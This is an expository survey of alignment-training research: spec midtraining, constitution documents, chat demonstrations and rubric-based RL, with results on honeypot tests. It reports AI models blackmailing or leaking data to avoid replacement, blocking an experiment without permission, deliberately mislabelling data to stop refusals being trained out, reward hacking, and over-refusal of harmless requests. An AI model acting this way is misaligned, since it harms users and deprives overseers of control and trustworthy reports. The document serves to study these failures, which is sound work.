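Stories and constitution documents might also work by changing what a model learns from later examples. A demonstration usually fits more than one lesson. For example, an assistant that declines to recommend a bribe might be following the law, protecting its user or obeying its developer. Li and colleagues designed model spec midtraining to settle such ambiguities in advance. A model spec is a document, such as Anthropic's constitution, that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. Before a model learns from demonstrations, Li and colleagues train it on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

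Li and colleagues illustrate the method with chats in which the assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One spec attributes these preferences to valuing affordable, accessible things, and another attributes them to liking American culture. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about the affordability spec and another copy on documents about the American spec. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

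The two models generalised differently. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in unrelated fields such as art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the intended values less strongly. These results are averages over four training runs, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain them.

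There are two ways in which the documents could have produced this result. Reading about American values might make a model more pro-American whether or not it later learns about cheese. Or the documents might change the lesson of the cheese chats, which is the effect that Li and colleagues want. Baines and colleagues separated the two in an approximate reproduction with six small open models. If T is the strength of the value after a given combination of training, the effect specific to the combination is

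[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

The first bracket is the documents' effect on models that learned from the cheese chats, and the second is their effect on models that did not. If the documents simply add pro-American sentiment, the brackets are equal and the result is zero. A positive result means the cheese chats strengthen the documents' effect.

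Baines and colleagues calculated this for both values in all six models. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the largest effect for American values, 0.16, but none for affordability. Mistral's Nemo showed the reverse, with 0.20 for affordability and almost nothing for American values. The evidence that the documents shift values on their own was much stronger. For three models, the versions trained on the American documents were more pro-American without the cheese chats than with them.

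The cheese experiment therefore shows that documents can change how a model generalises, but it does not show that they do so reliably in small models. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and did not have all of the original data, which could explain some of the inconsistency.

### Specs in the honeypots

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a honeypot in which the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can protect itself by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The spec they wrote for this kind of situation explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why reasoning that the end justifies the means goes wrong for a model with limited knowledge. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

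Li and colleagues trained two open Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then on chats in which the assistant follows it. Each chat had a single exchange and used no tools. For comparison, they trained other copies only on the chats, with the assistant's written reasoning included. The table gives the misconduct rates they reported and those Baines and colleagues measured when they retested the released models.

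| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, measured again | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Chats with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents greatly reduced misconduct in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, the chats accounted for most of the reduction, and in the new measurements the documents lowered misconduct by only another 3 percentage points. Li and colleagues also found that Qwen3's misconduct fell close to zero without any documents as the number of chats with written reasoning grew towards 80,000. When the chats had no written reasoning, the documents let Qwen3 reach a similar result with about a sixtieth as many examples.

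The test is far from the training data in format, since the model has to use tools and discovers the threat for itself. It is much closer in subject, because the spec discusses self-preservation at length, which is what the test measures. A model that had learned only how an AI should respond to its own replacement could do well without becoming more honest elsewhere. Anthropic's stories about everyday conversations are further in subject from the honeypots than Li and colleagues' documents.

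The effect also weakened when some of the later chats contradicted the spec. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the replies in Qwen2.5's chat training with contrary ones, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the same 2% led to a rate of 65%, so the documents still reduced misconduct considerably. With 20% contrary replies, the model trained on documents returned to the rate it had before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only at 80%.

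To test what a spec should contain, Li and colleagues used the same honeypots to compare three specs they wrote around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third expanded them into many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. Both longer specs led to less misconduct than the bare rules.

The explanations had a particular advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5 this appeared 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3 the rates were 6%, 2% and zero. A model can misuse a rule more easily when it hasn't learned what the rule is for. Detailed subrules also reduced misconduct overall, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer must choose between reasons and rules.

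### Positive traits in Gemini 3 Flash

In June 2026 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported trying these methods on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. The team started from a short list of positive traits. For document training, it generated forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers about a world in which Gemini has these traits. For chat training, it generated answers to requests for difficult advice using a system prompt that described the relevant trait, and removed that prompt before training.

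They chose four tests that differ from this data in at least one major respect. In one, Gemini acts as a therapist while another model plays a client with increasingly severe delusions and tries to get Gemini to confirm them. In another, an auditing model has five turns to provoke a violation of a particular trait and adapts its approach during the conversation. The other two involve tools. One tempts the model to break constraints to reach a performance target, and the other threatens its autonomy.

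Training on chats improved results on all four tests, by amounts that ranged from mild to significant. Training on documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gain from chats. As in Anthropic's experiments, documents were much better than chats at teaching the model to list the intended principles. But the team's first document-trained models could recall the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. The dispatching experiment showed the same gap between reciting and acting.

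The team spent many weeks without getting a positive result from documents, and often damaged the model's abilities. This damage can distort safety tests, because a model that can no longer use tools may make up an excuse for not acting, which the test may count as a principled refusal. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant seemed to help, as did mixing ordinary chat data into the later training.

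The team also found that repeated patterns can teach an unintended lesson even when each example is sensible. To teach judgement about when to act, they wrote chats in which the assistant asks users to clarify vague requests. The model then asked users to clarify everything, including "What is 1+1?". In many early documents, a character criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right, which the team thinks sent a confused message. The documents that worked best explained how to balance the traits against each other and when not to apply them. The team did not test these choices separately, so their advice is based on experience more than on experiments.

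A model can pick up the style of its training answers without any visible effect on its conduct. After noticing that many training answers began by validating the user's feelings, the team removed those answers and retrained the model. The retrained model opened 20% of its replies this way, down from 26%, but was no better or worse at resisting the delusional client.

Conversations with sustained pressure are a hard test for document training in particular, because a model has to keep acting on a principle while someone argues against it. According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) found that constitution documents helped in several settings, but had weaker effects where models had to resist active pressure or where conflict arose after fine-tuning. The Gemini results fit this pattern only loosely, because documents helped on most of the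 difficult tests, though usually less reliably than chats.

### Anthropic's result beside OpenAI's

Anthropic found that training on documents and stories cut blackmail by more than two-thirds, but OpenAI found that what its documents said made little consistent difference outside multiple-choice questions. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
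|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | Claude and its constitution, plus fiction about AIs that follow it | Invented AIs that choose between a good and a bad action |
| Amount | Over 300 million tokens in one mixture | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | General chat and tool-use examples, followed in the persistence test by RL for harmless conduct | Imitation and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
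| Tests | Blackmail and other honeypots, questions about the constitution, an automated assessment of conduct | Multiple-choice questions, seven chat tests including blackmail, tasks with tools |
| Comparison models | One that skipped the documents | One that skipped the documents and one that read documents with the opposite message |

The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, though OpenAI raises it as a possible limit. Anthropic used a similar amount, and Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens. But the models may differ in size, and a larger model might need more text.

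OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings differ partly because they compared their trained models with different models. If OpenAI had trained only on the aligned documents and compared the result with the baseline, as Anthropic did, it could have reported a modest success in chat. Anthropic's improvement is much larger, but comparing with the baseline may overstate how much of it came from the documents' message.

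The choice of tests also matters. Both companies used a version of the same blackmail scenario, and their results on it agree in direction, with OpenAI's aligned-document model doing better than its other two models. The disagreement is therefore mainly about conduct less similar to that scenario. Scores on Anthropic's automated assessment improved, but its document experiments didn't include direct equivalents of OpenAI's tests for secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming problems.

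Some evidence suggests that the later training matters. In the ship-dispatching task, Baines and colleagues compared imitation with RL on decisions where following the charter and maximising profit gave the same answer. After imitation, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34% more than a control when the charter and profit conflicted. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the more profitable crew. OpenAI's RL on mathematics and code similarly did not reward its model for acting on what the documents had taught, whereas Anthropic's RL rewarded conduct that the documents recommend.

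The documents could still account for much of the difference. Anthropic's documents name the model being trained and explain its principles, while OpenAI's describe many unrelated AIs. Li and colleagues' results favour explanations, but their models also learned from chats that demonstrated the same spec, and OpenAI's models did not.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training each copy of a base model on one of four kinds of text: Anthropic's documents and stories, matching texts with contrary principles, OpenAI's scenario documents, or unrelated web pages. For each kind of text, half the copies would then go through RL for harmless conduct and half through RL on mathematics and code alone. Researchers would repeat the training several times for each combination and run both companies' tests on every copy.

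If Anthropic's texts still reduced misconduct after RL on mathematics and code, but the scenario documents did not, the content of the documents would explain the disagreement. If both kinds helped only after RL for harmless conduct, the later training would explain it. If both reduced blackmail but neither reduced cheating or secret rule-breaking under either kind of RL, the two companies would mostly have measured different things. If texts stating contrary principles worked as well as Anthropic's own, the benefit would come from the topic.

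A developer who could do only part of this should train one model on Anthropic's texts and another on the versions with contrary principles, put both through RL on mathematics and code, and compare them on OpenAI's tests with tools. If the model trained on Anthropic's texts did clearly better, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the topic, to helpful later training or to a test that resembles the documents.

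## Chat examples: showing the right act and explaining it

Developers usually teach a model good conduct with chat demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues compared several sets of them, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. The assistant behaved well in every set, but some sets improved the model's behaviour far more than others. The researchers concluded that the reasons an assistant gives matter more than the action it takes. But the sets differed in more than their reasons, so these experiments alone can't establish that conclusion.

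### Transcripts of an assistant declining honeypots

Kutasov and colleagues began with training data that closely resembled the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the assistant assesses damage to fishing vessels and may lose the work to a rival AI. Staff suggest in emails sabotaging the rival before the two systems are compared. They sampled responses to these scenarios and used a language model to remove every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens.

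The researchers tested the model on three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. On average, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, although every training transcript showed an assistant declining a very similar temptation. They also tried choosing transcripts by their scores from a preference model, which predicts what replies people would prefer, but this worked even less well. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

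The origin of the transcripts may explain the small effect. Sonnet 4 already declined most honeypots, and the filter kept the kind of replies it would normally give. The inoculation experiments suggested that training on replies a model is already likely to give has little effect. The filter also discarded the cases in which the model misbehaved, so the training data contained no better responses to the scenarios it handled worst.

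The researchers then generated new responses with an extra paragraph in the system prompt and removed that paragraph before training. They tried several paragraphs, each promoting a value such as honesty, transparency or deference to human decisions. The most effective one combined several of these values and told the assistant to object openly to rules it considered unjust but leave the final decision to humans. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and increasing the data to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. Results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

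In the fishing-vessel transcript, generated without an extra paragraph, the assistant spends most of its reply on vessel safety and the threat from its rival, then rules out sabotage in one sentence. In a transcript generated with the combined paragraph, an assistant has the chance to falsify performance data to avoid an unfair evaluation. It says this would be deceptive, agrees that the evaluation is unfair, and plans to document the problem and raise it through the proper channels.

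Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on well-behaved replies preceded by a paragraph that told the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They report that this reduced misbehaviour further. The method is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the paragraph makes a good reply more surprising, which should strengthen the reply's effect on the model.

### Advice to users who face a dilemma

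The most efficient dataset consisted of chats that Kutasov and colleagues call "difficult advice". In these chats, a user can achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. The conversation with the power-grid architect described earlier is one example. The dataset contained no honeypots, but training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts did.

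Claude produced the advice data in six steps:

1. It receives the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worries the developers, which is taking extreme action to advance its own interests. It lists the principles in the constitution that seem relevant.
2. For each principle, it invents types of prompt and specific scenarios, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. It drafts a system prompt and a message from the user.
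4. It revises them to make them more realistic, for example by removing an introduction in which the user gives their name.
5. It writes a reply under a temporary system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude reads the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the reply to follow it more closely.

The researchers then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Misbehaviour was 2% without the prompt revision in step 4, which was within the margin of error of the full process, and 19% without the final rewrite of the replies.

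| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Declined honeypots, ordinary replies | 30 million | 15% |
| Declined honeypots, replies written with the best extra paragraph | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |
| Advice from the full process | 3 million | About 1% |

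The quality of the replies seems to matter more when the examples are less like the test. Training on honeypot transcripts generated with an extra paragraph in the system prompt was enough to bring misbehaviour down to about 3%. The advice drafts also came from a model with extra instructions, but they barely helped until Claude rewrote them.

An excerpt from the blackmail test suggests how training a model on advice to other people might affect its own conduct. Models without this training that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area and argued that their goal was too important to abandon. After training on the advice data, the model listed five options and weighed the case for each. It rejected blackmail as an abuse of private information and accepted the shutdown because the company had followed a legitimate process. The answer resembles the advice in the training data, but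 here the model is advising itself. It may have learned a way to work through dilemmas that applies no matter who faces them, although one published excerpt is weak evidence of this.

The advice data tests transfer to a new format and role more than transfer to a new subject. Advising a user is very different from acting in a honeypot, but the process that generates the data starts from a description of the behaviour that the honeypots test. Kutasov and colleagues also preferred system prompts that gave the model reasonable goals which a badly aligned model could misinterpret, much as the honeypots do.

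The broader assessment of conduct is better evidence that the effect generalised. Kutasov and colleagues ran an older version of their automated assessment on the advice-trained model and on models trained on the smaller and larger sets of honeypot transcripts. The advice-trained model had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behaviour, although it was trained on far less data.

### Good blackmail scores and failures elsewhere

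A honeypot test uses a few situations to estimate how a model behaves in many others. Training on near copies of those situations can make the estimate unreliable. For instance, the model may learn not to exploit compromising emails but remain just as willing to falsify a report. Developers can then use its blackmail score to tell whether the training worked on blackmail, but not to predict whether the model will falsify reports.

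Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, which seems to have improved its behaviour mainly on similar prompts. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic didn't train on the honeypots. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. It agrees, though, with the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4, in which honeypot training improved results on the near test much more than on the broad assessment.

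Published scenarios can also stop being useful as models improve. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports repeating the blackmail scenario with four recent models, none of which committed blackmail under ordinary prompting. It concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such scenarios and found that newer Claude models still fail in some of them. In one simulation, a model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on welfare grounds. Five Claude models each faced this scenario 20 times. Each model blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs, though it always told the team.

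In another experiment, Claude models had to label whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told instead that developers would penalise the "compliant" label, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time.

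These failures matter for training on ethical reasons because the models often acted to protect something they described as morally important. A model that has learned to reason about values may give its own judgement too much weight when that judgement conflicts with its instructions. Lynch and colleagues didn't test whether any particular training data caused the behaviour. They also deliberately searched for failures, so the rates don't show how often these models misbehave in ordinary use.

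### Adding tools that the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues tested their explanation that Claude's safety training had lacked tool use by running a smaller version of their usual post-training, focused on alignment data, on a Haiku-class model. The model's rate of misbehaviour in the honeypots fell only slightly and soon levelled off, which is consistent with their explanation.

To see whether more varied chats would help, the researchers applied RL to an early version of Sonnet 4's base model that had already learned to imitate chat transcripts. The original training tasks covered many topics, but most were harmful requests or attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, with little or no system prompt. For the new versions, they kept the user's message and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which tried to justify helping with the harmful request.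 The model never needed the tools, and it was always talking to a human user.

Mixing these tasks with the original ones made the model improve faster on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues call the gain small but significant in their detailed results, although they call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in their introduction.

If a model stops behaving like the trained assistant when tools are present, training on chats that include tools could weaken that association, even if the tools go unused. The tool descriptions would then be a cue, like the Python format that brought back misalignment in the insecure-code experiments. But the researchers changed the system prompts at the same time. The longer prompts might have taught the model to resist justifications for bad behaviour, which would also help in the honeypots. A version that added only the tool descriptions would separate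 these explanations.

### Four ethical theories and one kind of harm

Anthropic's advice covers a wide range of dilemmas. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether good examples about a single kind of harm would also affect behaviour beyond that harm. They call this effect emergent alignment, the reverse of emergent misalignment.

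They started with Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to be helpful without safety training. They then wrote four short constitutions. The consequentialist one defines right action by its results, and the deontological one by duties that hold whatever the results. The virtue one emphasises good character and judgement, and the subordinate one tells the assistant to serve goals set by humans.

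For each constitution, the researchers took harmful requests and had a much larger model repeatedly criticise and revise the small model's replies. When a user asks how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, all four final replies decline. The consequentialist reply explains that doing so would harm colleagues and damage trust, and the deontological reply says that every person has rights and dignity that no benefit can override.

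The researchers trained each model on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The broad version had safety examples from many categories, while one narrow version had only examples about harassment and the other had only examples about illegal acts. Before training the narrow models, the researchers removed prompts that overlapped with a chosen test category, so the harassment examples contained nothing about chemical or biological harm, and the examples about illegal acts contained nothing about misinformation.

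The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The last two columns show the categories removed from the narrow training data.

| Constitution | Broad training, all harms | Harassment only, all harms | Illegal acts only, all harms | Harassment only, chemical and biological | Illegal acts only, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
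| No safety training | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 44.3% | 13.3% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% | 44.3% | 28.9% |

All the narrow models improved greatly, even on the categories missing from their training. Training on illegal acts generalised further than training on harassment, perhaps because many other harmful requests also involve breaking the law. Both kinds of test use the same format as the training data, a chat in which someone makes a harmful request. Del Pinal and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from refusing too readily.

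### Why the ranking of constitutions changed

The broad consequentialist model gave harmful answers to 13.8% of the chemical and biological requests, the worst result of the four broad models. Among the models trained on harassment alone, the consequentialist model did best on those requests and was also the safest overall, whereas the virtue model was the safest overall of the broad models.

Broad training includes examples from most of the tested categories, so a model can learn directly which requests to refuse, and the constitution has less influence on its refusals. A model trained only on harassment has to extend what it learned to other harms, and different reasons may lead it to do so differently. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that some ethical perspectives are better represented in the pretraining text and therefore give the model a more coherent character to follow in new situations.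 They didn't directly measure how well each perspective is represented.

Another possible explanation is that some reasons fit certain categories better. "This will hurt people" applies to weapons as easily as to harassment, while a concern for truth applies especially well to misinformation. After harassment training, the virtue model, whose constitution emphasises truth, gave harmful answers to 9.3% of misinformation requests. The subordinate model, whose principle of serving humans gives it little reason to refuse such requests, did so for 51.9%. But the deontological model did worse on misinformation than the consequentialist one, 26.7% against 18.9%, even though lying breaks a familiar moral duty.

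Chance could account for the smaller changes in ranking. After harassment training, the consequentialist model led the virtue model by 3.5 percentage points across 240 prompts, with five answers to each. The standard error of this difference is about 1.6 points if all the answers are independent, but 3.7 if the five answers to each prompt always agree. Each version also came from a single training run.

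### From refusing requests to holding an ethical view

The researchers also asked the models whether they endorsed 360 statements about ethics. Before safety training, the model agreed with utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism, on 61% of the relevant questions and with deontology on 63%. Consequentialist harassment training raised agreement with utilitarianism to 84% and reduced agreement with deontology to 32%. Deontological harassment training raised agreement with deontology to 96% and reduced agreement with utilitarianism to 35%.

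To measure how specifically a model had moved towards its own theory, Del Pinal and colleagues compared the change in agreement with that theory to the average change for the other three:

V = Δ(own theory) − average Δ(other theories)

For the consequentialist model trained on harassment, agreement with consequentialism rose by 23 points, while agreement with the other theories fell by an average of 22.1. Its score is the difference between these changes, 45.1. If training had raised agreement with every theory equally, the score would have been zero.

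The ranking changed here too. The consequentialist model scored 49.1 after broad training and an average of 33.9 after the two kinds of narrow training, but the deontological model rose from 20.4 to 37.5. The virtue model was hard to assess because the original model already agreed with 93% of the virtue questions. The subordinate model often hedged, especially after broad training.

These results are evidence against the idea that every constitution merely made the model generally nicer. They are weaker evidence of a full ethical character, because the training replies often stated the theory. The deontological reply about the co-worker, for example, includes the claim that the rightness of actions doesn't depend on good outcomes. A model that learned to repeat such sentences would do well on the ethical statements even if it didn't apply the theory in difficult decisions.

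### Whether the reasons made the difference

Del Pinal and colleagues trained models on refusals that gave different reasons for the same decision, and the models generalised differently. This supports the view that reasons affect what a model learns from an example, as in the cheese experiment, where different explanations of the same preferences led to different values. It doesn't show that examples with reasons work better than examples without them, because the refusals included explanations under every constitution.

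Kutasov and colleagues' honeypot experiment comes closer to that comparison, but its better replies differed from the ordinary ones in several ways. They sometimes showed better actions as well as better reasons, such as objecting openly instead of merely declining to cheat. They were probably also less typical of Sonnet 4, so training on them would have changed the model more. The researchers say in a shorter account that they rewrote the responses to add deliberation about values, but their detailed account describes generating new ones, which can differ in wording, length and decisions as well as reasons. The comparison with 8,000 transcripts matched the number of examples, but the researchers don't report matching their length.

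The advice experiment shows that adding reasons isn't enough. Even the drafts presumably explained their recommendations, since they were replies to requests for advice, written with encouragement to follow the constitution. Yet training on them left misbehaviour at 19%. The final rewrite may have supplied better reasons, better recommendations or answers further from the model's usual habits, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

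The source of the replies can also matter. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use raised its rate of leaking confidential information from 4.6% to about 24%. Removing harmful actions from the data made no meaningful difference. Harmless records from Gemini 2.5 Flash led to slightly more leaking than harmless records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A set of examples can therefore teach undesirable behaviour even when every visible action in it is acceptable.

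The closest controlled comparison of training on reasons and training on acts is *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Kim and Kim split each of 256 replies to harmful requests into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the explanation. They then fine-tuned small base models on the refusals alone, the explanations alone or both, in each case adding the same 1,024 ordinary examples.

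They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about blowing up a balloon. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column averages four tests that include attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

| Safety replies | Answered harmless requests, two tests | Complied with plain harmful requests, two tests | Complied in the harder safety tests |
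|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% | 25% |
| Explanation only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% | 20% |
| Refusal and explanation | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% | 21% |

Explanations made the model somewhat safer in the harder tests, whether or not they followed a stock refusal. They reduced mistaken refusals only when there was no stock refusal. Moving the refusal from the start of the reply to the end also raised the share of harmless requests answered, to 60% and 54%. Mistaken refusals therefore came largely from the model learning to open with an apology whenever a request looked dangerous.

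The model also answered more of the harmless requests when explanations named the requested act and what was wrong with it (80% and 72%) than when they referred only to "such a request" or similar (66% and 60%). A specific reason gives the model more information to distinguish blowing up a house from blowing up a balloon. Kim and Kim tested only single chat replies, so their results don't show whether explained refusals would improve behaviour in tasks with tools.

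Results from reinforcement learning give less support to the claim that training on reasons generalises better. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) rewarded one copy of a 27-billion-parameter model for moral reasoning and another for moral actions. The two copies' scores overlapped almost entirely in scenarios that required an ethical choice.

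## Rewarding good conduct in one domain and testing in others

A model trained on chat demonstrations imitates the replies in the data, whereas in reinforcement learning (RL) it learns from scores on replies it writes itself. In RL, the model can therefore learn only from behaviour it already shows at least occasionally. If it admits a mistake in one reply out of ten, RL can make this a habit, but if it never admits mistakes, there are no such replies to reward.

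A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but it can't easily check whether a reply is honest or suitably cautious. For such qualities, developers use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good reply. Another language model usually judges the reply on each criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give a common way to combine these judgements:

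reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the reply's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. In experiments on medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training with such checklists worked better than training with a single overall rating.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used rubrics to reward a model for good conduct. They then tested whether the model also behaved better in fields and tasks the rewards had not covered.

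### A sample conversation and its rubric

In one of their training conversations, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. The assistant has previously cited a 2020 trial with impressive results, and the user can't find it anywhere. The user asks whether the trial is real and wants only claims that will stand up after publication. The rubric has four criteria:

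- The reply clearly retracts the claim about the trial.
- It contains no invented citations or links, and no unsupported precision.
- It summarises the evidence with suitable caution, and separates Crohn's disease from ulcerative colitis, a related illness.
- It offers only claims that the user can check and defend.

The sample reply meets all four. The assistant withdraws the claim, explains that the better evidence is for ulcerative colitis, and suggests describing the treatment as promising but unproven for Crohn's disease.

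Suppose the criteria have equal weight and each scores 0 or 1. The sample reply earns the full reward of 1. A reply that apologises and then cites another invented trial earns 0.25, for the retraction alone. A third reply might retract the claim and simply tell the user to ask a doctor. It deserves credit for the retraction and for inventing nothing, but it contains no summary and no claims to check, so it should earn 0.5. A careless judge might also pass it on the last criterion because it makes no indefensible claims, which would raise the reward to 0.75. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this error "vacuous credit" and identifies it as a failure mode of rubric-based RL. If it happened often, the model could learn to say less rather than to be honest.

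### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits and twelve domains, including health, law, education, engineering and creative writing. They gave a language model a description of one trait and one domain, and had it write a realistic conversation in which neither generic helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough. In an engineering example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, but the change would require new firmware. The rubric favours the least risky plan, which limits any update to a few robots on their chargers and sets clear conditions for stopping it.

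One of the traits, corrigibility, directly opposes the stereotype of the treacherous AI. A corrigible model accepts correction or shutdown, preserves human oversight and does not manipulate people. Truthfulness and fairness are also among the traits, but some others, such as "dense usefulness" (fitting a lot of practical help into a short reply), have little to do with the stereotype. The data therefore rewards good assistance in general, not only counter-stereotypical conduct.

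Jagadeesh and colleagues made these conversations 5% of an otherwise standard RL mixture. They also trained a baseline model from the same starting point, with the same amount of compute but only standard data. They did not train either model on synthetic documents about the desired behaviour beforehand.

On new conversations about seven of the traits, the average score was 0.406 for the baseline and 0.607 for the trained model, with improvement on all seven. Corrigibility rose by the largest proportion, from 0.264 to 0.468, but remained one of the two lowest scores. This test is close to the training data, because the same process produced the conversations and rubrics for both.

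The far tests were 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built independently. They covered deception, reward hacking, health, mental health and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and the mean gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were statistically significant.

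If the training had no effect, we would expect improvement on about half of the tests, so 44 is far too many to attribute to chance. But some of the tests are closely related, such as two versions of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, so their results are not independent evidence. The error bars also cover only variation between test samples, not between training runs.

### Other explanations for the gains

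To separate the effect of the rewards from that of the conversations, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative far tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

This contrasts with OpenAI's experiment on documents, where texts about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs both seemed to help in chat. The topic of the training data may matter less in RL, because the model learns from its own replies and not from predicting the user's message. The helpfulness reward was also a neutral control, so it shows that the conversations weren't enough by themselves, but not what would happen if the researchers rewarded dishonesty in them.

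The trained model also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday conversations. To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers compared the models only on prompts that both had answered. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Seven of the 20 tests measure the trained traits, which raises that average. Their mean gain was about 0.20, compared with about 0.06 for the other 13. On the test of scheming, the two models scored almost the same when neither refused (0.549 for the baseline and 0.551 for the trained model). They also scored almost the same on a test of deception in written reasoning (0.613 and 0.610). This suggests that some of the gains came from the model learning to decline doubtful tasks more than to carry them out honestly.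 Those gains still have some value, because refusing can be the right response in such tests.

The models may also have recognised the tests. The researchers addressed this with 16 evaluations based on real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but the mean gain was only 3.6 points. The overall mean gain of 9.1 points implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37 evaluations. Test recognition could explain part of this difference, but ordinary use may also offer fewer chances to misbehave, which would leave less room for improvement.

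Loss of ability is unlikely to explain any of these results. The trained model matched or exceeded the baseline on every capability test, and it scored 0.305 on a difficult set of programming tasks, compared with the baseline's 0.234. Its written reasoning was also at least as useful to a monitor for detecting misconduct as before, in the three tests that measured this. In one of these, which tempts the model to deceive while using tools, misconduct fell from 91.3% to a still high 67.8%. This is a considerable improvement, given that the trait data never rewarded good conduct in tool use.

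### Health alone, and everything except health and science

The main experiment used so many domains that the training conversations probably shared topics with some of the far tests. One domain was AI research, including oversight and safety mechanisms. The researchers therefore trained two more models, using separate domains for training and testing.

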